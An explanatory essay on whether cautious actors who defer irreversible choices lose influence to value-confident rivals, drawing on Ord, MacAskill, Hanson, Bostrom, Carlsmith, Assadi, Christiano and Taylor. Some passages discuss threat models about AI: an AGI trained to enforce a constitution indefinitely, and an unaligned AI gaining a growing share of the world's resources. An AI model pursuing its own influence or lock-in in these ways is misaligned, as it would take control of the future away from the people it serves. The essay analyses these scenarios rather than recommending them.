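# Does restraint by cautious actors hand the future to those sure of their values?

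## Why some people want to put off irreversible choices

Some philosophers and researchers who study the long-term future want humanity to put off irreversible choices until it better understands what is worth wanting. These are choices that later generations could not undo, such as how to divide up space or what values to build into powerful machines. The best-known versions of this proposal are in *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord and *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by William MacAskill, both Oxford philosophers.

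The main worry about the proposal is that if some groups wait and others do not, those that press ahead may end up with most of the wealth and power. Their values will then shape the future, whether or not anyone has examined them. This is the selection argument, the claim that competition removes cautious actors from influence, so that restraint leaves the future to others. A cautious actor is a person, group or state willing to defer irreversible choices because its values may be mistaken. A value-confident actor is sure enough of its values to act on them irreversibly now. It need not be aggressive. For example, a peaceful religious community that settled an empty planet and permanently fixed its creed there would qualify.

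### Irreversible choices and lock-in

A choice is irreversible when later people cannot realistically undo it. Extinction is the clearest example, but Ord's category of existential catastrophe covers any event that confines humanity to a bad set of futures, including a collapse from which civilization never recovers and a civilization that survives in a terrible form it cannot escape.

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as one set of values in power, that becomes practically impossible to reverse. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill points out that the rulers of a locked-in society might be able to change course and simply never do it. He prefers the definition in Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in*. It says that lock-in happens at a given moment if people are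 really uncertain beforehand about how some feature of society will turn out in the long run, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any serious probability afterwards. Lock-in in this sense is a matter of degree, and society can go on changing after it. For example, the moment that settled whether the United States or China became the dominant world power could fix a great deal, even though the dominant country's system of government might later change many times.

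MacAskill compares this to molten glass, in a passage quoted by Schliesser (2022) in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*. While the glass is hot, it can take many shapes. It then sets into a shape that may be beautiful or deformed, unless it shatters first.

Option preservation means avoiding choices that no one can undo, so that later, better-informed people can still make them. Much of it is ordinary institutional design. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, also by MacAskill, recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless someone renews them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for a definitive agreement opened five years later and took another four years to produce one. The temporary terms helped bring in countries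 other than the United States. MacAskill would treat the rights of AI systems and the ownership of space resources the same way, because nobody yet knows the right answer to either.

Keeping options open requires making some institutions and ideas durable, to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox. Candidates include free speech and an international rule, modelled on antitrust law, against any one country becoming too populous. Ord sees the same tension and leans towards commitments like constitutions, which are very hard but not impossible to overturn.

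### Why moral doubt gives waiting a value

The case for waiting starts with past moral errors. In early interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery on the ground that some people could not have good lives without it. If such thinkers could be so confident and so wrong, people today are probably making errors of similar size without noticing. MacAskill concludes that people should put effort into learning what is right and preserve their ability to act on what they learn. Bostrom (2013) had already argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that, because humanity is deeply uncertain about its ultimate aims, there is great value in preserving its ability to recognize what is good and pursue it.

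Suppose a society must choose between two irreversible plans, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and has a 60 percent chance of picking the better one today. A century of inquiry would raise that chance to 90 percent, but the delay would reduce the better plan's value by 1 percent. The expected value of waiting is then 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, compared with 0.6 for acting now.

That calculation assumes that the society will still control the decision a century later. Let *s* be the probability that it does, and suppose that a decision by anyone else is worth nothing. Waiting is then better than acting only if 0.89 × *s* is greater than 0.6, so *s* must be above roughly two thirds. The threshold is lower if whoever takes over might also choose well. Most of the disagreement over restraint is about what determines *s*.

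Lukas Gloor, whose work on preventing future suffering appears in the same collection, makes a related argument. Leaving the decision to wise descendants helps in futures where they are in charge, but those futures need help least. Bad outcomes come mostly from cases where events pass a point of no return and compassionate people never get control. Gloor still sees value in keeping options open but thinks its advocates have overstated it.

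### The long reflection

The most ambitious version of deferral is the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what it values before doing anything irreversible. In Ord's plan, humanity first reaches "existential security", then reflects, then sets about achieving its potential. *For A Deep Reflection* opens with Ord's description, in which security gives humanity "room to breathe".

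Security in this sense requires the risk to keep falling or to be extremely small from the start. *What is existential security* reproduces Ord's figures. A steady risk of 1 percent per century would give humanity only another hundred centuries on average. If the risk fell by a tenth each century (1 percent, then 0.9, then 0.81), the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be a little over 90 percent.

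Ord guesses that the reflection would take centuries or more, with ordinary life and most kinds of progress carrying on meanwhile. MacAskill has spoken of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and elsewhere of a million years. Both regard such delays as tiny beside a future of billions of years. Ord estimates the yearly loss from galaxies drifting out of reach at about one part in five billion.

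During this time people would commit themselves only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as better knowledge of the world, more capacity for empathy and more cooperation. AI systems could supply arguments, but MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell an obedient AI to find out what is right and then do it, even if there are moral truths to find. If people still disagreed after all the debate, they might compromise by giving different parts of the universe over to different ideals.

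More recently, MacAskill has made the long reflection part of a broader idea. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as any intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. It compares society to a teenager who has no idea what career to choose but can tell that an education will help. The long reflection is one form a viatopia could take. Others might put more weight on material abundance, or on the ability to avoid negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than some available agreement would.

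Critics have questioned several parts of the scheme. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, asks who authorized MacAskill's "we" to legislate for humanity, and argues that real moral pluralism would have to tolerate closed-minded people as well as open-minded ones. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that safety and keeping options open trade off at every step, in which case separate phases make little sense. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, fears that any authority strong enough to enforce a long reflection could itself lock in the world's values.

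### Why advanced AI could make choices permanent

Rulers have often wanted their values to last forever. They failed partly because they died, could not determine what their successors would believe, and left behind institutions that drifted from their intentions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people, might remove each of these obstacles. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, observes that such systems need not age or die, that digital error correction could preserve a very detailed record of someone's values, and that operators could reset a system whose goals had drifted.

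Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine how a single dominant power might keep a constitution in force indefinitely. Forethought has published MacAskill's version of their argument.

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the constitution's enforcement as its goal.
2. It gives that AGI authority over the machines that do the work of soldiers and police, and has it watch for attempts to build disloyal ones.
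3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. From time to time it reloads the original and uses it to check whether the working systems still have their original goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what they meant, whereas courts today have to interpret their text. Two countries could use the same method to bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify what the other's machines would follow.

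Values could also last through copying. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s with an AI that closely imitated his personality, filling every seat in the Politburo and every post in the army and police with copies of it. A regime that designed its own population would hardly need police, since its subjects would sincerely approve of it. Even without a dictator, if ordinary people could choose the preferences of their children and their machines, they might pass on the moral outlook of their own time so faithfully that later generations stopped developing new ones.

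The point of no return could arrive before any of this technology exists. A government that is secure for ten years might use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He estimates that the variance in how good the future might be will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

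Hanson doubts that long life produces fixed values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change, and software decays even though it does not age. Checking a system against a stored original partly answers this, because it targets drift inside the system, but it does not stop outside rivals. MacAskill therefore needs a further condition, either that one power dominates all the others or that territory is much easier to defend than to take.

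### Four kinds of restraint

"Restraint" can mean doubting one's values, developing slowly, refusing to take resources, or refusing to use force. People often treat these as the same thing, but an actor can do any one of them without the others.

A democracy unsure of its own values might still develop AI as fast as it can, to stop a more confident autocracy from dominating the world and settling the question of values for everyone. Forethought's list of possible measures for keeping the future open includes faster AI development in democracies, though it also includes ways of slowing AI down.

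People can want to slow AI down without doubting their own values. MacAskill expects that the leaders of both the United States and China would want to slow a very rapid burst of AI progress, because an economy that doubles every six months threatens whoever currently holds power. A ruling party with complete faith in its doctrine could hold AI back just to protect its own position.

A state might also develop AI as fast as it can, have no doubts about its values, and still decline to take resources that nobody owns. MacAskill suggests a treaty clause that would make claims beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. A country that signed it would give up those claims but could otherwise carry on as before.

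Refusing to use force leaves peaceful routes to power open. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe how a country or company could reach the solar system's resources first and come to dominate everyone else without military action, possibly without making anyone poorer in absolute terms. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so the advantage of getting there first could be enormous.

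Evidence about one of these is therefore only weak evidence about the rest. A state that gave up a weapon may have had no doubts about its values, and a movement with many doubts may be growing quickly.

### The selection argument in numbered steps

Advocates of deferral supply much of the material for the case against it. MacAskill warns in *What We Owe the Future* that under a policy of laissez-faire the ideologies that build the greatest military power and try to eliminate their rivals would suppress all the others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that rapid growth could favour the "least morally conscientious actors", because they cut corners on safety, ignore ethical limits and seize new resources first. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

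1. Restraint costs influence. An actor that holds back gains less wealth and power than a similar actor that does not.
2. Influence compounds. Whoever has more can use it to gain more still, so an early gap widens.
3. No one stops the unrestrained.
4. Early gains are permanent.
5. Therefore restraint cedes the future to those who do not practise it.

Whether restraint reduces an actor's influence (premise 1) depends on how much the actor loses by waiting. It also depends on whether a cautious actor can build flexible influence, meaning resources and power whose final use it can decide later, as fast as a confident rival builds power for a fixed purpose. The history of states that restrained themselves is also relevant to this premise. The record of ideologically certain groups is relevant to premise 2, since their early advantages may compound or fade.

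Assadi is most useful on premise 3, that no one stops the unrestrained, and lists three conditions that could each hold off competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many states, and a strong advantage for defenders. Disputes about binding agreements are therefore disputes about premise 3. Disputes about defense also bear on premise 4, because conditions that let a cautious actor keep what it has also let one that grabbed early keep what it took. Some people want cautious actors to take power first and stop the unrestrained themselves, which would make premise 3 false.

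Someone who thinks competition can produce good values may accept all four premises and still ask why step 5 should count as a loss. The 2026 dispute over slowing AI is mainly about what a developer or country gives up by going slower than it could (premise 1) and whether anyone can get its rivals to slow down too (premise 3).

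## The argument that competition removes the cautious

The selection argument is hardest to answer when it assumes very little. Actors sure of their values can come to dominate by growing slightly faster than cautious actors for long enough, if nobody stops them, even if they are few at first and not unusually clever. Much then depends on how large the difference in growth is and how long it lasts.

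### How a small lead in growth becomes control

Suppose a value-confident group starts with 1 percent of the world's resources and grows by 20 percent a year, while everyone else starts with 99 percent and grows by 15 percent. Each year the ratio of the small group's resources to everyone else's rises by a factor of 1.20/1.15, or about 1.043. After *t* years the ratio is (1/99) × (1.20/1.15)^*t*, which gives these shares:

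| Years | Share of the faster-growing group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 25 | 3% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 108 | 50% |
| 150 | 86% |
| 200 | 98% |

The group reaches parity after about 108 years. If the race ends after 50 years, perhaps because every resource has an owner by then, it holds only about 8 percent. The same growth advantage can leave the group as a minor faction or in almost complete control, depending on when the race ends.

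Everyone else meanwhile grows richer, and after 50 years has more than 1,000 times what they started with. The argument is about shares, so it matters most for things in fixed supply, such as land or stars, and for military power, where strength relative to rivals is what counts.

A one-time loss from caution reduces a group's share of resources much less in the long run than slower growth does. Suppose two groups start out equal, and the cautious one gives up a fifth of its resources once, then grows as fast as its rival. Its share falls from 50 percent to about 44 percent and stays there. If it instead loses nothing at the start but grows by 14 percent a year while its rival grows by 15, its share falls to about 29 percent after a century and just over 1 percent after five centuries, and keeps falling towards zero.

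A group that pauses loses share only while the pause lasts, though the loss can be large. If it stops growing for ten years while an equal rival grows by 15 percent a year, its share of their combined total falls from half to about 20 percent. If it then grows as fast as its rival, it stays at 20 percent. Ord's long reflection, in which most kinds of progress continue, would cause a smaller loss unless it meant leaving alone resources that rivals were using.

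This comparison assumes steady growth rates. If growth speeds up, a single delay can leave an actor further and further behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a toy example in which two economies follow the same accelerating curve, e^(*t*²), but one is a single unit of time ahead. Even if the follower loses no more time, the leader's economy is e^(2*t*+1) times as large, which is about 20 times at *t* = 1 and about 150 times at *t* = 2.

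Societies can grow at lastingly different rates because they reinvest different shares of what they have. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated factories that could double their own number in two years if they did nothing else. If a society devotes 75 percent of its factories to building more, its stock grows to 1.75 times its size every two years. If a society devotes only half, and uses the rest to make life better or safer, its stock grows to 1.5 times its size. If the two start equal, the second has about 18 percent of their combined factories after 20 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that if even one country dropped its permitting rules and grew as fast as it could, it would soon have most of the world's industry.

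They also expect some conscientious actors to lower their standards to keep up. Those actors would survive the competition but would no longer be cautious.

### What selection favours at a frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) analyzed how this pressure would affect civilizations spreading through space. He wanted to predict what alien colonization would look like from Earth, but thought similar reasoning might apply to human settlers or to companies exploring new products. He modeled space as mostly empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars.

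1. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony. The longer the colony stays, the more resources it has.
2. The colony spends those resources on launching new seeds. Seeds cost more if they are faster, or tough enough to survive collisions with dust.
3. Some seeds fail on the way. The first to reach an unclaimed oasis keeps it, because nobody can enforce property rights there.
4. Colonists have varied values, each colony acts on its own, and the process continues for a very long time.

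Let *R* be a colony's resources at launch, *C* the resources each seed requires, and *A* the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. The colony then has *G* = *R*/(*C* × *A*) surviving offspring on average. If a seed travels a distance *x*, and the time from one landing to the next is *T*, the family line advances at an average speed of *x*/*T*. Hanson works out how the outermost colonists behave by maximizing *x*/*T* on the condition that *G* is at least 1, so that the line does not die out.

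Suppose each colony at the edge had ten surviving offspring. Some colonists could give up nine of them to leave earlier or to build faster seeds that take more resources. They would still replace themselves, and they would pull ahead of the other colonists, who would no longer be at the edge. The edge is therefore stable only when each colony there has one surviving offspring (*G* = 1), which leaves it nothing to spare for anything except moving on. Colonists who keep some resources back for art, happiness or moral inquiry fall behind.

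If seeds face a constant risk of destruction per unit of distance, then at the edge a million seeds that are twice as penetrating are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences try to catch up and have no interest in staying to build a lasting civilization.

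Some of the model's results suggest that waiting does not always lose. If the risk per unit of distance is constant, colonists at the edge wait to launch their seeds until growth at home has started to slow, because leaving sooner would waste the best years of growth. Once the wave of colonization has settled into a steady pattern, they will also wait any length of time for the returns on an investment, provided those returns keep up with the wave. In the model, then, consumption and idle delay put colonists at a disadvantage, but patience itself does not. A cautious group that kept accumulating resources while it made up its mind would avoid much of that disadvantage.

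Hanson also considers a slower second wave that lives on whatever the first one left. At 79 percent of the first wave's speed, its members would reach only about half as much of the universe, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

The mechanism needs many rounds of selection. In a March 1998 mailing-list exchange, the cryptographer Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions, leaving the interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that they would stay untouched for long, but said that someone would have to build a model to find out. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's colonists travel in short hops, so selection can act over many generations. If settlers launched straight for distant destinations, there would be few generations, and competition among them might produce different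 behaviour.

Coordination could also change the result. Hanson (2008) wrote that how our descendants treat their environment depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. His 1998 model shows what happens if they do not coordinate at all, so it is a poor guide to how likely they are to coordinate.

### Why a cautious society may be unable to protect itself alone

Competition could have similar effects inside an ordinary economy. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines people whose minds run as software and who can copy themselves almost instantly. To stay competitive, they hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized modules, buying arithmetic from one supplier, language from another, and eventually a module that decides how to run their lives. People who prefer to think for themselves are like hobbyists who grow their own vegetables, and they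 are gradually outcompeted. The economy could become extremely rich with nobody conscious left in it. In a milder scenario, the workers are still conscious but do nothing except repetitive work.

Bostrom claims that past progress gives no good reason to rule out either outcome, but he does not predict them. He calls those who still care about things like friendship, play and conscious enjoyment "eudaemonic agents", and he describes two ways they might be outcompeted. They could lose everything and die out, or they could keep their numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards nothing, as happens to the slower-growing majority in the table above.

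Bostrom regards the shrinking share as a disaster too, because others would use up matter and energy that could have supported good lives. But he accepts that eudaemonic agents could gain from productive neighbours with different values, if those neighbours add enough to the total. Ten percent of an economy of 1,000 is twice as much as half of an economy of 100. A falling share is therefore a loss only when rivals take what the cautious would otherwise have had, or become strong enough to rob them.

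Bostrom thinks a cautious society could not simply control what happens inside its own borders. It would struggle to stop highly competitive types from appearing, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if they could. Even if it succeeded, by taxing those types and subsidizing eudaemonic ones, it would grow more slowly than societies without such taxes, and selection would then act between societies instead of within them. A society that foresaw this might drop its policies long before any rival overtook it.

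He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could keep evolution under control. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, or even a moral code so widely shared that it was self-enforcing.

Bostrom also gives a reason to think the outlook for cautious actors is less bleak. In a general war over resources, eudaemonic agents would probably not all be on one side. Factions would compete for allies, and if advanced minds could commit themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents would end up in the winning one with their security guaranteed. They could then survive despite being less efficient. The winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, but Bostrom sees war as a wasteful and dangerous way to create one.

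### Races that a bargain can end, and rivals that no bargain can satisfy

Some races leave everyone in them worse off. Suppose two civilizations race to settle space, and each burns 90 percent of what it captures to move faster. If each takes half the territory, each ends up with 5 percent of the original resources. They could have had nearly 50 percent each by agreeing to go slowly and split the territory. In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a colonization race like this, along with arms races, to illustrate negative-sum competition. Everyone in such a race has a reason to want an agreement, though one may be very hard to reach or enforce.

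Carlsmith argues that people too often confuse this problem with a harder one, in which one side's values give it an advantage. His clearest example is a civilization with locust-like values, which wants only to grow and consume resources. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would accept the bargain above, because burnt resources can't be made into paperclips. The locust-like civilization would turn it down because the other side has nothing to offer it. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster, and it wants to burn galaxies anyway.

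Carlsmith presents such cases as failures of Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, if one actor uses a strategy to gain influence, a similarly sized group with different values can gain as much by using an analogous strategy. Several more familiar differences in values might also make the assumption fail.

Scruples about means can put a group at a disadvantage. A group that refuses to lie, cheat or steal has fewer options than one that does not. Some effective methods might also be bad in themselves, for example if the fastest-growing economy relied on suffering or tyranny. Carlsmith thinks the success of liberal societies over the past century is too little history to show that no harsher system could do better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives blackmail as another example. A group that values many lives, including those of its own members,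 cannot credibly threaten to destroy them, but a sufficiently callous group can. Because scruples apply year after year, they could permanently lower a group's growth rate.

Reflection also takes time. People who never ask whether their strategy is causing harm may get ahead of people who stop to check, even if they would be horrified to learn that it was. A group that reflects once, before a major decision, is delayed only once, but a group that reopens the question at every new opportunity might permanently slow its growth.

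Competition can also favor groups that accept value drift, the gradual change in what a group's successors want. Groups with no lasting commitments don't have to spend resources controlling what their descendants value. Carlsmith lists this as a possible disadvantage for good values, but it would hurt value-confident actors at least as much, because a movement that wants to preserve its creed forever must keep spending resources to do so.

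An audience member objected that many of these differences could help either side, since people with bad values may have scruples and attachments of their own. Carlsmith largely agreed. He admitted it was "a little cheat-sy" to search through every possible set of values for one that would beat his own, and saw some hope in the possibility that real competition might never produce such a set. He also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land.

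That concession weakens the case for worrying about any particular locust-like rival. It weakens Hanson's argument less, because his mechanism doesn't require anyone to start out with locust-like values. Colonists with ordinary preferences vary, the fastest take the frontier, and after enough generations the people on the frontier care mainly about staying there. Carlsmith similarly suggests that those who come to value power or growth for its own sake may do better than those who treat it as a means.

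He thinks the best futures would probably require firm limits on this kind of competition, such as a ban on creating agents with locust-like values. He also finds the amount of control involved frightening. How much of an advantage wastefulness gives depends on the physics of space travel and on how easily settlers can defend what they hold.

### What the spread of farming shows

In Assadi's account, competition has already remade human life once, through the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food than foraging on the same land, so farming societies could support more people. As their populations grew, they came into conflict with foragers over territory and tended to win. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or became farmers.

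Early farmers were worse nourished than foragers and had more disease, so Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen the change to farming. The writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody decided to make it.

Assadi offers this only as a plausible interpretation of the evidence. If it is right, a way of life can take over almost the whole world without anyone planning it, while making many of the people who adopt it worse off. That supports the claims that advantages compound and that people may be unable to stop those who have them.

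Farmers' displacement of foragers is weaker evidence about deliberate restraint, because foragers were not holding back out of doubt about their values. No one in the Stone Age could have organized a worldwide agreement to limit farming, so the case cannot show that such an agreement would have failed. The industrial revolution also later transformed the societies that farmers had built, so their victory was not permanent in every respect. To lock in its gains, a modern winner would need something that early farmers lacked, such as machines that could enforce a constitution indefinitely.

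There were also exceptions. Assadi suggests that the Andamanese, who live on islands in the Indian Ocean, kept foraging because farmers could not reach them until navigation improved. Some of them still live by foraging.

### Three conditions that could stop the process

Isolation gave the Andamanese what Assadi calls a strong defensive advantage, which let them ignore their competitors without losing control of their own future. Such an advantage is one of his three conditions. The other two are strong coordination and a world government, which could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted.

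People can sometimes coordinate without a ruler. To prevent overfishing in the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved along one spot every day, and the fishers themselves enforced the rules.

Any of the three conditions would have to last. A world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time Earth can still support life.

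Without any of them, Assadi expects what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Anyone who agrees can calculate a minimum probability for it:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose someone gives each of these failures a 60 percent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all three is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22 percent. This is a minimum because a world government could exist and still fail to control competition. If there is also a 20 percent chance that humanity first goes extinct or loses power to uncontrolled AI, the figure falls to about 17 percent.

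Assadi does not defend any particular numbers, but offers the formula to show how confident a person must be to dismiss the danger. If the three failures are equally likely, the chance of each would have to be about 37 percent or less to bring the minimum down to 5 percent.

The conditional probabilities are easy to get wrong. Someone might think that coordination has a 60 percent chance of failing overall, but an 80 percent chance if attempts to form a government have already failed, because the same rivalries would obstruct both. With the other two figures unchanged, using the 80 percent figure raises the minimum from 22 to about 29 percent.

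The assumption behind the formula is also open to doubt. Many practices that seem to put countries at a disadvantage survive today, even though there is no world government and coordination is patchy. Assadi gives the example that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Constitutions and religions can also shape societies for centuries without obviously being the most competitive option.

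He replies that the modern period may be unusual. People are far richer than they need to be to survive, so they can afford some inefficiency, and technology changes too quickly for selection to settle on the best institutions for any one stage of technology. If growth reached physical limits and technology stopped changing, both protections could disappear. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that the strongest pressure would come in a distant and speculative future.

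Assadi's 22 percent is also not the probability that restraint will fail. In an evolutionary future, value-confident actors lose control too, so cautious actors might not have saved themselves by being bolder. The figure leaves out the risk that a value-confident state conquers the world and imposes its doctrine on everyone. The cautious would then have lost completely, but Assadi would class the result as a world government and a future that someone chose.

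## The reply that cautious actors can compete now and decide later

A cautious actor can gather resources now and decide later what to use them for. A foundation whose trustees can't agree on a cause can still invest as aggressively as one whose trustees agreed years ago. Hanson's colonists could likewise be patient as long as they kept accumulating resources. If this holds generally, then premise 1 of the selection argument, that restraint reduces influence, is false for people who are restrained only by doubt about their values.

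Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), gave this reply its best-known form in September 2019. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, he imagines a world where unaligned AI, which doesn't share human aims, controls 1 percent of resources and people control the other 99 percent. The assumption is that any group of people with as many resources as the AI can gain as much flexible influence as it does. If that holds, people could expect to keep 99 percent of the influence over the distant future.

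Christiano wants people to have flexible influence, meaning influence that they can decide how to use later, because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants paperclips will probably begin by making money and building factories. People with their own capable AI could do the same and keep the profits. This is called strategy-stealing, a term from game theory for using a strategy that the opponent could have used, whether or not the opponent did.

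Christiano has no clean proof of the assumption but treats it as a plausible default. He expects groups with different aims to strike efficient bargains eventually, so the main open question is how much weight each group's aims receive. Most ways to increase that weight are ways of gaining resources, which other groups can easily imitate, but some ways are harder to copy. For example, in a parliament with obscure rules, one faction might advance its values through manoeuvres that no other faction could use.

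### Why 99 groups should end with 99 percent

The 99 percent figure comes from a symmetry argument by Jessica Taylor. In *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, she considers a game in which players divide a fixed total. Each player chooses an action, and the shares depend on everyone's actions and on a fact about the world that nobody knows. The game is symmetric, so its rules treat every player alike. Suppose 99 of 100 players want to limit what the last one gets.

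1. The 99 act as separate groups, each the same size as their rival.
2. Each group picks its action at random, independently of the others but with the same probabilities as the rival.
3. By symmetry, all 100 players then have the same expected share.
4. The rival therefore expects 1 percent, and the 99 together expect 99 percent.

More generally, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least that fraction of the total on average. For example, half the players can secure half, and two-thirds can secure two-thirds. The groups don't need to know the hidden fact or coordinate with one another.

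To copy a rival's strategy, cautious actors need to know what it is, and it has to work in their own situation. The best way to gather resources depends on where an actor is and what it already has. Taylor admits that it isn't obvious how to adapt one agent's plan so that another could follow it somewhere else.

Her theorem's guarantee also holds only for majorities. She describes a symmetric game in which the players who choose the most popular action split the whole prize. If there are 1,000 possible actions and a majority secretly agrees on one at random, everyone else can together expect at most a thousandth of the prize. Christiano similarly argues that favouring partners who share one's values is a good strategy only if those values are common, so a majority can copy it from a minority but not the reverse.

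Taylor's result is therefore reassuring if a few actors who are sure of their values face a large cautious majority. If the cautious are 10 percent of the world and everyone else is sure of their values, the result guarantees the cautious nothing. They could still keep their 10 percent if the others competed separately, but might lose it if the others combined.

### Expanding first and choosing later

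Carl Shulman made a related argument about space in 2012, in response to Hanson's prediction of a wasteful race. He imagined one civilization that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and another with locust-like values. He argued that the first could expand at nearly full speed until it reached the most distant galaxies available, and only then turn its resources to making lives good.

A cautious actor that puts off its decision only has to send some extra instructions with its probes. A self-replicating probe already needs an AI, star maps and a huge library of engineering knowledge. Shulman guessed that directions about what to do after the race might add one part in a billion to that data, and might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. The probe would then be a hundredth of a light-year behind rivals that had travelled ten billion light-years, which would matter far less than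 differences in the spacing of stars.

A probe's instructions could tell it to obey later orders, sent out behind the frontier, instead of giving it a final goal. A civilization that had not yet chosen a final goal could therefore expand in the same way as one that had.

Because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so the race ends before tiny differences in speed can build up. If space went on forever, even a delay of one part in a trillion would eventually let the faster side surround the slower one. Digital error correction would also help keep the probes' goals from changing along the way.

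Hanson accepted that this could work if the settlers competed as hard as everyone else and stopped only once they had fallen too far behind the frontier to matter. He thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

Shulman's figures are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for carrying a purpose to be an important disadvantage. They don't include what an actor loses by stopping to think or by refusing to use a method that works.

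### Letting machines compete while people think

In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano applies the idea to people who are still working out their values. Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals, and each wants time to reflect. They could agree to stop competing until they have finished, but they would have to halt both fighting and any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage. Christiano thinks that is too much to count on.

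He proposes that Alice and Bob keep competing but prevent the competition from affecting what they conclude. Today they could only partly do this, because years of rivalry would change them both. With aligned AI, they could leave the competing to machines that earn money, fight if necessary and keep their owners safe. Alice and Bob could live recognizable human lives, talk things through and change slowly, then tell their machines what to do with the proceeds.

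Christiano finds persuasion the hardest part of this to solve. People learn what they value partly by talking to each other, but every conversation is also a chance to manipulate someone. Bob might race to become cleverer so that he can out-argue Alice, and she might then have to race too. They could reflect separately for a long time, but they would learn nothing from each other and might not trust each other when they met again.

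Wei Dai worries that people may reason well only because competition forces them to. He points out that modern standards of evidence came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to match European living standards. He also thinks people hold beliefs partly as signals, so standards of reasoning can drift as fashions do. If machines take over the competition, it is unclear what would correct the drift.

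Christiano shares some of this concern. Under his proposal, a community with terrible habits of reasoning could keep enormous resources and spend them on something no one really likes. But he sees little historical evidence of permanent decline and notes that violence and insecure property play a large part in many of the cases people cite. Dai concedes that he has no direct evidence that decline would be permanent and relies on the decline he sees around him.

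Dai thinks bad deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guesses that about 10 percent would be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 percent to harder ones. He thinks competition might halve the first loss but would do little about the second. He worries most that AI will let people lock in a poor view before they have had a chance to abandon it, and he leans towards restricting some kinds of binding commitment. If Dai is closer to the truth, cautious actors could keep all their influence and still waste the time it gave them.

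### Where caution still costs influence

Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. He considers alignment the most important, since people can't compete through AI that won't serve them. Several of the others would be a problem for cautious actors even if alignment were solved.

People want things besides long-run influence, and spending on those things reduces their share of it. Suppose an AI with 1 percent of resources devotes all of it to the distant future, while people devote only a tenth of their 99 percent. The AI then contributes 1 unit to their 9.9, which gives it about 9 percent of the influence. A cautious group that devoted a tenth of its resources would lose much more against an equal rival that devoted everything, because its share would fall from 50 percent to about 9.

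Christiano calls this a one-time advantage and suggests that a majority could reclaim some of it, for example by taxing savers. The advantage is one-time if people set aside a tenth of their wealth and reinvest everything it earns, but it keeps growing if they consume nine-tenths of their returns every year. With returns of 10 percent, the AI's resources would then grow by 10 percent a year and people's by 1 percent, and the AI would catch up after about 54 years.

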